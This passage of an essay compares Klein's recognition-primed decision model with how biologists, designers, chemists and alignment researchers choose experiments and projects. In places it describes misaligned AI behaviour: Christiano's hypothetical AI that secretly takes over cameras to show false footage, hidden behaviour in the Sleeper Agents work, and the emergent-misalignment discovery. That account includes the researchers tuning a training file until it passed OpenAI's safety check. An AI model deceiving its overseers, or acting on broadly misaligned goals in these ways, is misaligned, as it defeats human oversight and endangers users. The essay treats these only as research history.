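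He taped the weekly laboratory meetings, where one member presents recent results and the others question them and suggest experiments. He relied on the tapes more than on notebooks or interviews because the scientists often couldn't remember how an idea had developed. He also interviewed the presenter before each meeting, partly about what he or she planned to do next, and again afterwards. People with a background in biology transcribed the tapes and coded them statement by statement.

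The coders recorded what scientists had expected, how they reacted when they were wrong, and which earlier experiments they drew on. Klein's model includes claims about all three. The coders did not record whether a scientist had considered one experiment or several.

### Results that nobody expected

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analyzed 12 meetings from three laboratories that Dunbar had observed. The scientists presented 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results (53%) contradicted their predictions.

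Nearly half of the results matched the prediction, and these usually led to the next experiment in a sequence the scientist was already planning, so there was often little left to choose. An interviewer using Klein's coding would probably class these steps as recognition, because the scientist carried on without considering an alternative. But the scientist may have compared several sequences when planning the project, and the later steps would not show this.

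After a surprising result, the scientists nearly always blamed the method first, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the 223 surprises by repeating the experiment, changing the method or running similar controls in other experiments. The surprise recurred in 84 cases, and by then the scientists had changed their explanations.

| Explanation | First time (223 results) | After it came back (84 results) |
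|---|---|---|
| Something wrong with the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| Something to do with the theory | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |

This is close to the part of Klein's model in which people reassess a situation when their expectations are violated. A surprising result also had a typical explanation and a typical next action, which was to check the method. The scientists' answers in interviews after the meetings suggested that they checked the method first because they knew how often methods go wrong.

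It was a reasonable bet, since only 51 of the 154 surprises they followed up, a third, ended with a theoretical explanation. Another 70 did not recur, and 33 recurred but still looked like faults in the method. The scientists judged these outcomes themselves, and nobody checked their judgments independently. The scientists did not follow up the other 69 surprises. If a third of those would also have ended with a theoretical explanation, they missed about 23 explanations, though they presumably dropped the surprises that looked least promising.

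Scientists can also avoid bad news by blaming the method. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, describes an experiment by Gorman in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. Some believed the feedback might contain errors, though it contained none. Among people told to look for evidence against their ideas, those who expected errors found the rule less often. They dismissed inconvenient feedback as error and spent time double-checking it.

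People may react like this even without much experience. Fugelsang and colleagues gave 32 people (average age 21) a theory about whether a red pill improves mood, then showed them data on 40 patients. They at first discounted data that contradicted the theory, as the biologists had, but took it more seriously as cases accumulated.

Dunbar's chapter gives a different impression of the biologists. He and Lisa Baker, then his graduate student, coded four meetings of an immunology laboratory and found "little attempt to explain away" surprises. The presenters produced 161 stretches of theory-building about the 18 unexpected findings, and only 18 stretches that explained them away. The laboratories differed, but the two counts are also compatible because Fugelsang and colleagues counted explanations per result, while Dunbar counted the amount of reasoning. A new theory may take ten minutes to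 work out, whereas a scientist can blame a reagent in one sentence.

Even in the immunology laboratory, scientists tended to ignore surprises that came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to surprises that contradicted a central assumption of their field or came late in the project.

The presenters had made no prediction for 30 of the 70 conditions they reported and had run those experiments to see what would happen. Klein's model explains little about such experiments. A scientist with no expectation can't notice a result that violates one, and if she can't say which results are likely, she can't plan what to do after each one.

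### Standard controls, and one open comparison

Biologists commonly accept that at least half of experiments don't work, according to Baker and Dunbar (1996) in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*. Woo and Walsh (2025) observed two materials science laboratories for two years and also found that attempts to produce data failed very often and for many reasons. Scientists use controls to tell the different kinds of failure apart.

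*Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery* (Baker and Dunbar, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of control in transcripts of biology meetings. A baseline control is identical to the experiment except that it leaves out the key ingredient. A known-standard control applies the technique to material for which the answer is well known, to check that the technique is working. The scientists used baseline controls when they were testing a hypothesis and known-standard controls when they were worried about error. The invented researcher's benign fine-tuning run is a baseline control. Running her scorer on 20 answers she knew were harmful and 20 she knew were harmless would be a known-standard control.

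This looks like the simplest version of Klein's model, in which a familiar worry brings a familiar action to mind. But in a second study, undergraduate science students matched controls to worries in the same way, and Baker and Dunbar think programmers could build both rules into software that designs experiments. A researcher may therefore think of the right control because somebody taught her the rule, without having seen the many cases that recognition is supposed to need.

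Their 1996 paper follows one meeting of a Canadian immunology laboratory almost line by line. A graduate student they call Ellen suspected that a certain enzyme was involved in a disease. She wanted to place a probe on slices of animal tissue and see which cells it stuck to, but she hadn't yet got the technique to work. At the meeting, she proposed using fresh frozen tissue instead of the chemically fixed tissue she had used before.

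Ellen had planned to concentrate on the tissue first. The head of the laboratory asked whether the experiment had a positive control, meaning cells to which the probe should certainly stick, and told her that it needed one "at the very very least". Without it, if nothing stuck, she wouldn't know whether her hypothesis was wrong or the technique had failed. Baker and Dunbar describe an experimental method as a frame with slots for things like tissue, reagents and controls, which scientists seldom build from scratch. The head of the laboratory noticed an empty slot and knew what belonged there without weighing alternatives.

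The group then openly compared frozen tissue with fixed tissue, asking which one other laboratories used and which was easier to work with. Ellen already had the frozen tissue, so she had done much of the work for that option. The head of the laboratory admitted he was biased toward fixed tissue because a laboratory he admired used it, and he wanted to be in the same position as that laboratory. Another student pointed out that even if both methods gave the same results, Ellen would probably prefer fixed tissue in future because it was easier.

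This was option comparison by any of the markers that distinguish the two accounts of choice, but comparing the options didn't settle the choice. Results would take five or six weeks, and Ellen could fit both kinds of tissue into two experiments started a week apart, so she planned to test one against the other. The head of the laboratory had been afraid that she meant to run ten separate experiments. When researchers can run two candidates side by side, as a group with spare chips can, it matters less which one they thought of first.

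Ellen had formed her hypothesis many months earlier, and the group hardly mentioned it. They judged the designs by whether the results would be interpretable, whether the experiment would work, what it would cost, and whether other scientists would accept it. A fire commander also asks whether his action will work. In a laboratory where half the experiments fail, much of a scientist's uncertainty is about whether an experiment will work, so testing a technique can be informative in itself.

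One meeting can't show how often scientists compare methods this way. Baker and Dunbar chose it because it contained a long discussion of possible experiments, so it probably included more comparison than a typical meeting.

### Remembered cases and familiar types

The molecular biologists Dunbar observed often named the earlier experiment that guided them, whereas Klein's fire commanders could rarely name a past fire that had done so. Dunbar's coders found 99 analogies in 16 meetings. The scientists used 31 of the analogies to design an experiment or repair one that had gone wrong. In 40 of the 99, a scientist compared two things within the same organism, and 31 of those 40 referred to a specific earlier case, usually from the same laboratory.

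The scientists recalled a specific case in only six of their 57 analogies with other organisms. More often they found the match by searching a computer database for genes similar to the one they were studying. In 17 of these searches, the match also gave them an experimental method to use. Neither account of choice allows for options that come from a database search. Researchers search for options in much the same way when they look for an existing experiment to copy before designing their own.

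In *Spontaneous Analogising in Engineering Design*, Ball, Ormerod and Morley tested whether people rely less on remembered cases and more on familiar types of problem as they gain experience. Eight company engineers, with an average of 15 years' design experience, and eight master's students, with an average of 3.5 years, spent an hour designing an automated car-rental facility while thinking aloud. A coder who didn't know which group each transcript came from then marked two uses of past experience. In one, which Ball and his co-authors describe as "recognition-primed", the designer recognised a type of problem and knew what sort of solution it needed. In the other, the designer recalled a particular earlier product and transferred parts of it to the new design.

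| Uses of past experience per hour | Engineers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of problem | 53.1 | 16.5 |
| Recalled a particular case | 11.3 | 29.4 |

One engineer, deciding where to put the screen, said he knew from experience that a low, angled one works for both tall and short people. Another remembered a ticket machine on which a consultant had suggested a wheel for scrolling through the options. Recognition made up 82% of the engineers' uses of past experience and 36% of the students'. This is good evidence for Klein's idea that experience merges individual cases into types. But one of the investigators did the coding, and nobody had checked whether a second coder would agree. The results also don't show whether designers who recognised a type of problem went on to consider other solutions.

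In this respect the biologists resemble the students, although their laboratories were among the best in the world. Most of those Dunbar followed were postdocs or graduate students, so some may still have been collecting cases. They were also talking to colleagues who knew the laboratory's earlier experiments, and a specific example is easier to discuss than a general impression. Details such as temperature can decide whether a biology experiment works, so it helps to remember exactly what somebody did last time.

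### What the group does

In the immunology meetings, Dunbar counted 176 interactions with colleagues about the 18 unexpected findings, or about ten for each, and only 23 about the 22 expected ones. *Sources of scientific creativity*, a study of a public research institute in Korea, reports that scientists reasoned together in 40 of 67 group interactions about unexpected findings, and that more than two of them agreed in only 23.

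The discussion often changed what the presenter concluded. At one meeting of an HIV laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and his colleagues changed seven of those conclusions. They narrowed three, widened one, replaced two and rejected one. About 30% of the inferences in that laboratory combined premises from two or more people.

Dunbar also happened to tape a discovery. A postdoc was studying two kinds of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and one in the joints. (Dunbar changed the details to protect the laboratory.) The postdoc expected each kind to go to its own organ but found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how this had happened, and the postdoc didn't know. The head then asked more specifically what the two kinds had in common that could let them into the heart. The postdoc thought of a colleague's experiments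 and suggested a shared chemical feature.

Others took up the idea but found that it didn't explain everything. They finally proposed that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and a different one starts the disease, whereas everyone had previously assumed a single mechanism. Other postdocs then suggested further experiments.

Klein's model describes part of this well. A violated expectation led to a new explanation, which led to ideas for action. But the model describes one person's thinking. Here the postdoc brought the surprising result, the head of the laboratory asked the useful question, and other people thought of the next experiments, so it is hard to say whose first option any of those experiments was.

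The group also makes it more likely that somebody will raise an alternative. Ellen came to her meeting planning to use frozen tissue, and the comparison with fixed tissue began when the head of the laboratory questioned her plan. Scientists may often think of one experiment on their own and compare it with others when colleagues ask them to. Dunbar's interviews with presenters about their plans, before and after the meetings, could show how often a meeting changed the next experiment, but his chapter gives no count.

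The laboratory groups talked mostly about surprises, so we can't tell from these records whether discussion or unfamiliarity led to comparison. The same is true of the pumping-station fire.

Scientists also often work with two hypotheses at once. One HIV researcher proposed that a gap in the virus's genetic material might be filled either by an enzyme from the cell or by one from the virus, and based a series of experiments on these two possibilities. Klein's model permits this, but an experiment meant to separate two explanations can be judged only against both. The researcher therefore has to imagine its result twice, once under each hypothesis, whereas a fire commander picturing his hose teams at work usually imagines just one course of events.

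### Experts on unfamiliar problems

Klein expects recognition to weaken when people leave the kind of problem they know. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe an experiment, published in 1983, in which Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, spent a long time working out what the problem was and proposed a few abstract solutions. Chemistry professors, who were outside their field, went almost straight to solutions and proposed many concrete ones, as undergraduates did.

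That is what Klein would predict, since the people with relevant experience sized up the situation carefully and considered few options. Schraagen's 1993 experiment is harder to reconcile with Klein's model. He asked psychology professors, graduate students and undergraduates to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. Some of the professors worked on the senses, and the others worked in different areas of psychology. Both groups of professors worked longer than the students and produced more solutions.

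Both groups of professors also used mental simulation and, like de Groot's chess players, progressive deepening, so they imagined their studies step by step even outside their own area. They may have produced more solutions partly because they spent more time on the task. Repeatedly improving one design could also have raised their count, which doesn't distinguish versions of the same design from competing designs.

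Mental simulation didn't make up for missing knowledge, though. Other specialists judged the sensory psychologists' studies to be much better than those of professors from other areas, whose designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. An accomplished physicist who moves into alignment research may have the same trouble. She can imagine an experiment clearly and still not foresee that the scorer will wrongly count pasted training text as harmful.

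Schunn and Anderson thought both tasks were too much like engineering, because participants had to achieve a practical result and never saw how their ideas turned out. In their own task, participants had to explain why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. They gave participants two theories and a computer program for designing experiments and seeing simulated results. Four professors who studied memory took part, along with six from social and developmental psychology and 30 undergraduates. Everyone thought aloud and had up to 40 minutes.

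The program had six variables, such as the time between study sessions and the type of memory test, and it allowed almost 400,000 different experiments, too many for anyone to compare. Schunn and Anderson describe the skills people use to choose among them as if-then rules. One rule, which any scientist could use, is to hold a variable constant if it has nothing to do with either theory. Another is to avoid settings that would make everyone's memory look almost perfect or almost useless, which requires knowing something about memory experiments. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists use many of the general rules and that bright undergraduates lack many of them. The groups of professors were so small that Schunn and Anderson also flagged differences at p < 0.2, a much looser standard than the usual 0.05, so small differences between the two groups deserve little weight.

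A rule like this resembles recognition because a cue triggers an action without a comparison of options. But participants used the rules to build an experiment one setting at a time, whereas a commander thinks of a whole action at once. Klein's coders would probably have classified many of these experiments as newly constructed options.

Susan Trickett and Gregory Trafton came closest to observing scientists use mental simulation at work. In 2007 they reported on recordings of experts interpreting data. When the experts were unsure what the data meant, they often asked "what if" questions, in which they supposed that something was true, imagined what would follow, and compared that with what they saw. In a second study, Trickett and Trafton varied how uncertain the experts were and again found more of this reasoning under uncertainty. These scientists were imagining how the world might behave,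 whereas Klein's commanders imagine themselves acting on it. The results therefore support the model's account of how people build a story, but provide much less evidence about how they check a plan.

The scientist's field seems to matter too. In 2009 Trickett, Trafton and Schunn found that physicists dealt with anomalies by mental simulation, while experienced weather forecasters mentally altered the image on their screen. Novice forecasters compared one image with another.

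### What the recordings leave out

Think-aloud records are best at capturing thoughts that people can put into words as they have them. Recognition is fast and may leave a person with nothing to report. In the car-rental experiment, the experimenters prompted anyone who was silent for more than five seconds, but a designer could recognise a problem and settle on a solution in less time than that. What she then said might be the thought that led to her choice, or an explanation she added because she had to keep talking. A quick comparison of two options could also go unspoken, so silence isn't evidence for either recognition or comparison.

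These experiments also removed most of what makes choosing difficult. A participant in Schunn and Anderson's study could run a simulated experiment in moments, and the only effort required was predicting its results. The computer recorded every setting she chose, but if she thought of another experiment and dropped it before touching the mouse, researchers could learn of it only from what she said.

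Recordings of meetings have a different bias. They are likely to overstate how much scientists compare options, because people at meetings explain their plans to a boss and colleagues, and a comparison is a good way to justify a plan. Researchers probably make most next-step decisions between meetings, when they start runs, repeat failed steps and look at odd results on their own. If the invented researcher starts her control before lunch, her colleagues will hear only about the result at the meeting.

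Still, memory is a worse record than either. Dunbar asked the postdoc who had presented the immune-cell result how the discovery had come about, first a week later and again after one, three and nine months. The postdoc never recalled the analogies people had made at the meeting, or that the others had reasoned out the result with him. Klein's interviews were more detailed and may have recovered more.

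None of the recordings captures how scientists choose a project. Dunbar selected projects that had just started or were about to, so the scientists had already made the main choice. Yet he thinks the heads of these laboratories were so productive because they chose difficult, risky topics that had no ready-made techniques. Each of them also ran some low-risk experiments. He had no comparison group of less successful laboratories, so he couldn't test whether choosing risky topics explained their productivity.

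## What alignment researchers say about how they choose

Alignment researchers have written a good deal about how they work from day to day and how they pick projects, which Dunbar's recordings don't show. If recognition needs many earlier cases, their posts and interviews should describe them recognizing the next step but comparing options when they choose a project.

Most of this writing is advice from people who have done well in the field, and they may recommend methods they don't follow themselves. It is also a few years old. Only one of the most relevant posts that LessWrong lists under research taste is from 2026, and it is about whether AI models can complete safety research.

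### Lists and scores

The clearest description of a researcher comparing options is *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), in which Dane Sherburn lists the questions he uses to choose between projects. He learned them as a trainee on SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. He asks, for example, whether he would get feedback within the first week, how easily he could leave the project, and whether it might make AI more dangerous.

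To judge impact, he suggests estimating how many "microdooms" a project would prevent, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. One commenter thought a whole microdoom sounded like a lot for a solo project and proposed counting in nanodooms, which are a thousand times smaller.

Sherburn's list of 11 questions counts as comparison only because he says he uses it to choose between projects. He could ask any of the questions about a single project and start work if the answers were good enough, which would be serial evaluation with a long checklist. One of the questions is whether he can imagine a result that would change his mind, which is the step Klein's model needs before it fits research.

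In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah also suggests that researchers write down their ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they disagree with. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so the ratings give researchers much more feedback than testing does, though of lower quality.

He also advises researchers to take a week or two every year or two to list other promising directions and ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch. His reason is that researchers often start on a problem "more due to circumstance than contemplated decision". If he is right, many project choices involve neither recognition nor comparison, and the people around him seldom do what he recommends.

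Other researchers sent Olah suggestions. Rachel Prudden imagines that another group has already published the paper she has in mind and asks herself whether she would be excited to read it. She is simulating one project without comparing it with others. Andy Matuschak describes the mistake of rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it looks feasible, when he could often develop a deeper version by waiting.

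Christian Szegedy says that most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that people at first called most of his best work useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are unlikely to be giving advice on research taste.

### Trying an idea and following it

Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes his general approach and particular projects in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni. Sometimes he starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. At other times he notices that something seems to work and follows his intuition, filling in the reasons during the project.

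One of his projects of the second kind was about situational awareness, which includes whether a model can tell that it is being tested. He woke up with an idea for a question, tried it on some models, and got an interesting result. He knew that other people cared about the topic, but he says he "just hadn't explicitly ranked it." He chose this project by recognition, which contradicts the hypothesis.

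In another project, Perez was filtering huge datasets for difficult questions to put to models when a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. She sent him some examples right after the meeting, and he changed the whole project's direction that week. He adopted her suggestion without weighing it against other options, much as the chiefs at the pumping station deferred to the specialists.

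After about a day of experiments, Perez writes them up with his motivation for them, sends the document to people he trusts, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. He says the most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. His first idea has usually already passed the test of whether it works, so his colleagues help him judge whether it is worth doing.

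Perez also describes a trap that Klein's model doesn't guard against. A project can make some progress but not enough, and while he is working on it he can truthfully say that it is useful. In Klein's model people reconsider when an expectation fails, but a slow project may never clearly fail. To avoid this, Perez keeps other promising projects in mind and compares the current one with them.

He did this when he was spending a fifth of his time on tests for undesirable traits in models. An outside company wrote the test questions, and each round took about a week. He felt a language model should be able to write them, spent a weekend trying, and ended up with working tests. He then dropped his main project because the tests were so much more promising. He compared the two projects only after following a hunch far enough to have results from both.

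A commenter on the interview objects that Perez picks whatever looks quick and whatever other people are talking about. The commenter expects this to produce publications that make little difference, because somebody else would probably have done similar work. Perez thinks they disagree partly about whether alignment research has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out.

The objection points to a difference between research and firefighting. A commander loses nothing if every other commander would have thought of the same action, but a research project loses much of its value if several other groups are about to do it. Recognition brings the typical action to mind, so an experienced researcher's first idea for a project may be a good one that her colleagues have also had. This matters less when she is choosing the next step within a project, because nobody else is about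 to run the control she needs.

Perez thinks his approach suits work with quick, informative experiments, and periods just after a new model generation, when there are many easy discoveries. He advises junior researchers against relying on it unless a mentor can check their direction. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what the team should demonstrate in the *Sleeper Agents* paper, which tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour.

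Neel Nanda describes something closer to Perez's other approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He begins with what it would take for advanced AI to go well, picks a goal that would help, and then looks for a task he can measure today as a proxy for that goal. This is deliberate, but it needn't involve comparing projects, because he constructs one by working backwards from what he wants. Neither account of choice describes this very well.

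### One proposal at a time

Paul Christiano's theoretical work resembles the highway rescue, where the commander considered one piece of equipment after another. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes thinking of a method for aligning an AI, imagining a plausible way it could fail, and then revising or replacing it. He wants a method that works in the worst case, so he rejects any that has a single plausible failure.

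His first example is an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and is trained to pick plans whose predicted videos people like. Christiano imagines that the AI understands the world better than the people judging it, and finds a plan to secretly take over the cameras and show pleasant but false footage. So he adds AI assistants to help people notice a plan's consequences. He then imagines that the AI has learned facts about off-screen events that no assistant can extract from it.

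His third proposal is to search for a model of the world that people can understand. He imagines the AI learning a model in terms of atoms, with no easy way to translate it into concepts people care about. On closer examination, he finds this story inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. This saves the proposal only until he repairs the story with a less detailed model.

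Christiano never ranks the three proposals, and each one addresses the failure he imagined for the previous one. His method therefore fits serial evaluation with mental simulation, but he looks much harder for flaws than a commander would. When he can't think of any, he makes the proposal more concrete so that a failure will be easier to find, whereas a commander would act.

He keeps what he calls a "stable" of strategies in mind, along with stories of how each could fail, and chooses his next step based on the state of that collection. If he has no failure story for a type of algorithm, he tries to invent one. If every algorithm looks doomed, he tries to think of a new one. If he can't, he checks the failure stories for mistakes. These rules match familiar situations to typical actions, as in the simplest version of Klein's model.

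Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano knows when a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah pointed out that people had years earlier raised hard cases for iterated amplification, one of Christiano's previous proposals. One was translating between two languages using people who each know only one.

Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. But he admitted that he could probably always have told a story about how iterated amplification might fail, and that until mid-2017 he thought it might work without too many big changes. So he had not applied his rule, at least not strictly. He added that there is no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and switching to a new one. A coder would have the same difficulty deciding whether Christiano was repairing one option or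 considering a second.

Christiano estimates that his overall approach has a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, which he calls high enough to gamble on. He also defends empirical work and wants it to continue in parallel with his own, but he judges his project mainly by whether its odds are good enough. This choice, too, looks more like satisficing than comparing options.

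### Daily decisions

Nanda's advice contradicts the hypothesis for next-step decisions most clearly. In *My research process*, he says that researchers should prioritise by how much information they gain per unit of time. He recommends that anyone who feels stuck set a five-minute timer and brainstorm possible things to do. He also recommends checking at least once a day, and at greater length once a week, whether there is something better to work on.

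Nanda recommends reading Steinhardt but ranks experiments more roughly. He says that early in a project it is hard to tell which experiments will be most useful but fairly easy to tell which are feasible, so researchers should often do the quick ones first. They can then compare experiments on speed alone, much as the fire officers who did compare options generally used one consideration.

He also advises people to keep choosing separate from doing, because they are different mental modes. Someone who follows this advice compares options at a weekly review and then works through the plan without reopening it. An observer who watched her only between reviews would probably see only recognition and miss the comparison.

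Nanda recommends this, and his reasons suggest that many people don't do it. He says that people can often think of a better idea very easily, but that by default nothing prompts them to look for one. This is some evidence about how researchers behave, since he observed it while mentoring others. It fits Klein's finding that people rarely look beyond a workable option.

Nanda also gives intuition a large role. His account of research taste includes gut feeling, explicit reasoning, conviction and a sense of what matters in the field. He warns that people usually feel conviction long before their intuitions are correct. When he designs an experiment, he often imagines that his hypothesis is true and looks for consequences he could test. He is simulating how a model might behave, as Trickett and Trafton's scientists did with their data.

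His success doesn't show that his methods work. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked how he had achieved so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck", partly because he entered interpretability when the field was tiny and about to grow.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest to describing next-step decisions as pure recognition. He says that his reflexes also guide daily choices in machine learning, such as what to measure and when to give up on an approach. But early in his career they led him to methods with difficult and beautiful mathematics, and he spent years on Bayesian machine learning before he understood why he thought it would never work. He now distrusts any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has no impressive results. This lesson about project choice took him years to learn, as Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition would lead us to expect.

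*Thomas Kwa's research journal* (2023) is easier to trust as an account of his choices because he recorded them as he went. After about 14 days of work, Kwa found a problem with a training run and wished he had checked for it sooner. He decided the project could continue because he could restrict the allowed moves in the next run. He repaired his plan, as Klein's model predicts, but ordering his checks carefully might have saved him much of that time.

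He then set that project aside to work on a method for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. In Kwa and Garriga-Alonso's dialogue in the same journal, Kwa says he hopes he has enough other ideas if the method doesn't work straight away, and expects to get some by looking at where it goes wrong.

Kwa wanted to compare possible projects but hadn't done so. He spent part of a weekend thinking about how to choose between research directions, which he had put off since leaving his previous job, and felt he lacked an up-to-date list of what everyone was doing. He also applied to five possible mentors, including Perez, so their decisions would partly determine his next project.

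*How (not) to choose a research project* describes a week that three other trainees spent on project selection with the researcher John Wentworth. They decided to look for a general way to define intuitive concepts such as roundness exactly, hoping it would also work for concepts like agency. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they concluded that the project "sucked" and went back to selecting one. They may have weighed several ideas at the start, but they rejected this one for its own faults before looking for another.

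### How well the hypothesis does

The table codes each description by the markers set out earlier for telling recognition from comparison.

| Author | Kind of decision | Process described | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherburn | Project, general method | Asks 11 questions to prioritise between projects | Comparison |
| Olah | Project, advice | Lists ideas for a mentor to score and makes a fresh list every year or two | Comparison |
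| Nanda | Project, general method | Works back from a goal to a measurable task | Neither |
| Perez | Project, particular cases | Tries a promising idea and asks for criticism afterwards | Recognition |
| Christiano | Project, his own | Judges that the chance of success is high enough | Serial evaluation |
| Three trainees | Project, particular case | Choose one, reject it, start again | Serial evaluation |
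| Kwa | Project, journal | Wants to compare directions but puts it off | Comparison, unfinished |
| Nanda | Next step, advice | Brainstorms and ranks by information per unit of time | Comparison |
| Christiano | Next step, general method | Imagines how one proposal fails, then revises it | Recognition, with simulation |
| Garriga-Alonso | Next step, general method | Reacts with reflexive scepticism or excitement | Recognition |
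| Kwa | Next step, journal | Expects one method's failure to suggest the next | Serial evaluation |
| Perez | Stopping, advice and one case | Keeps rival projects in mind and switches to a better one | Comparison |

The hypothesis does reasonably well for next-step decisions, where three of the four rows fit recognition or serial evaluation. It does badly for projects, because only two of the seven project rows are clear cases of comparison, or three if Kwa's unfinished attempt counts. A second coder might well classify some rows differently, particularly Christiano's two, and 12 rows are far too few for percentages to be meaningful.

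The advice and the accounts of particular choices differ more clearly. Sherburn, Olah and Nanda recommend or describe comparing options as a general method, but none describes a particular project he chose that way. The researchers who describe particular project choices mostly took up one idea, then kept or dropped it. The clearest exception is Perez's choice to switch projects one weekend.

Researchers may compare projects less than they advise others to. But the particular cases they describe in interviews are also biased towards sudden ideas, because those make better stories than ranking several projects and picking the expected one.

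Recordings of people working would avoid some of these problems. Nanda has published walkthroughs of his own research, and The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* recommends them to people who want to understand his methods. The walkthroughs have the usual drawbacks of thinking aloud, but they include steps that he later forgets.

### How a team found emergent misalignment

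Emergent misalignment, the phenomenon behind the invented researcher's 22 harmful answers, is a real discovery. Jan Betley, one of the discoverers, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it was "a totally accidental finding". *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also calls the phenomenon unexpected. Betley wrote *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, a step-by-step account of the discovery, because people kept asking how the team had found it.

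In October 2024, the team submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. They could have released it soon afterwards but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. They had a backlog of failed ones, including an attempt to train a model to write insecure code and see whether it could report that it did so. OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file because too many examples looked harmful.

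Betley could compare the items in his backlog, as the code reviewers could compare the changes waiting for review. He ranked the experiment that led to the discovery low and spent the first month on other things. He got to it only because the team spent more than three months on the extra work.

When he returned to it, he kept the plan and repaired it. He first removed examples with suspicious names in the code, but the file still failed the check. He then had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each example would look to a layman, from 0 to 100, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still passing. Klein's coders would have recorded this as one option, improved until it worked.

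After the model was trained, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values. The experiment was meant to ask about its code, and he says he doesn't know why he asked this. He may have recognised something without being aware of it, or he may just have been playing. An interviewer using the critical decision method could press him for the cues that prompted the question, but he would probably have to invent them.

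The model rated itself much lower than the original model did, which surprised Betley. Dunbar's biologists usually blamed their method first when a result surprised them. Betley told his colleague Anna Sztyber, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, since it might provide one if it was really misaligned. The model refused the request.

The first real test had come out against the idea, and the researchers could reasonably have stopped there. Instead they asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and on one attempt it gave a clearly misaligned answer. They had used serial evaluation, trying one test and then another without ranking them. This was efficient here because each test took only a few messages, so a careful comparison would have taken longer than running both.

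They were also lucky with the third question. In its final wording, it produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so asking it ten times gives a 40% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and reaching a 90% chance takes 45 tries. Betley is sure he asked far fewer than 100 times, but he no longer remembers the wording he used, which may have worked more often. He later found that the effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter check at OpenAI would probably have hidden it.

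Betley's explanation of his model choice shows how easily later knowledge gets into such accounts. He gives two reasons for using OpenAI's models instead of open ones. Fine-tuning them is convenient, and the effect is much stronger in GPT-4o than in the open models the team tried. The second can't have been a reason for the original experiment, because nobody knew about the effect yet. He may have meant it as a reason for staying with GPT-4o afterwards, but a coder who treated both as reasons for the original choice would record a comparison he couldn't have made at the time.

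A single famous discovery is a poor basis for advice about whether to follow a backlog. Most experiments that researchers rank low probably deserve their low rank, and nobody writes about the ones that fail again on a second attempt. Betley wonders whether other people have come just as close to something interesting and missed it. He suggests making a habit of noticing confusing results, as his team did when a model unexpectedly called itself misaligned. That habit helped him only after he had asked a question that he still can't explain.

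## Chemists' choices tested against results

Unlike Betley, most researchers can give reasons for a choice when asked, and studies of chemists have tested whether such reasons are the real ones. Chemists make long series of similar choices, so an observer can infer from them what a person was responding to, and can sometimes check how those choices turned out.

### The cues chemists use and the cues they report

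Drug designers often start from fragments, small molecules that they build into larger ones. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists at the drug company Novartis to look through about 4,000 fragments in eight batches and pick those they would be willing to follow up. The chemists had only vague guidance and no target for how many to pick.

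The team then trained two kinds of statistical model to predict each chemist's picks from 14 types of fragment property, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. One kind of model needed 2.1 types on average and the other 1.6. In a questionnaire afterwards, the chemists reported using about eight.

The types of properties chemists reported using had no systematic relation to the types that predicted their picks. One chemist named several properties but left out size, which predicted that chemist's picks best. Another wrote a list of criteria before starting and used it as a reminder throughout. The models of that chemist's picks supported the criteria about rings but not several of the others.

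This fits Klein's account of experts who respond to cues they cannot name. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that the chemists may have reconstructed their criteria afterwards from what they thought an expert should consider. An interviewer using the critical decision method could therefore record eight plausible cues when only two had affected the chemists' choices.

Chemists who used few cues could still combine them in complex ways. One chemist chose mainly by chemical groups, but judged them in combination. A certain pair of groups was attractive unless a third was present, and the third was acceptable if a fourth came with it. This is closer to recognising a pattern than to checking each group separately.

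The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than two cues versus eight. In tests on simulated choosers that used up to four criteria and made random mistakes 5% of the time, the team's models identified the criteria correctly. But real chemists were much less consistent, which makes weak cues harder to detect. The team had also removed fragments with unsuitable physical properties or undesirable chemical groups beforehand, so a chemist who truthfully reported avoiding such fragments may have had few to reject.

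### Disagreeing with colleagues and with themselves

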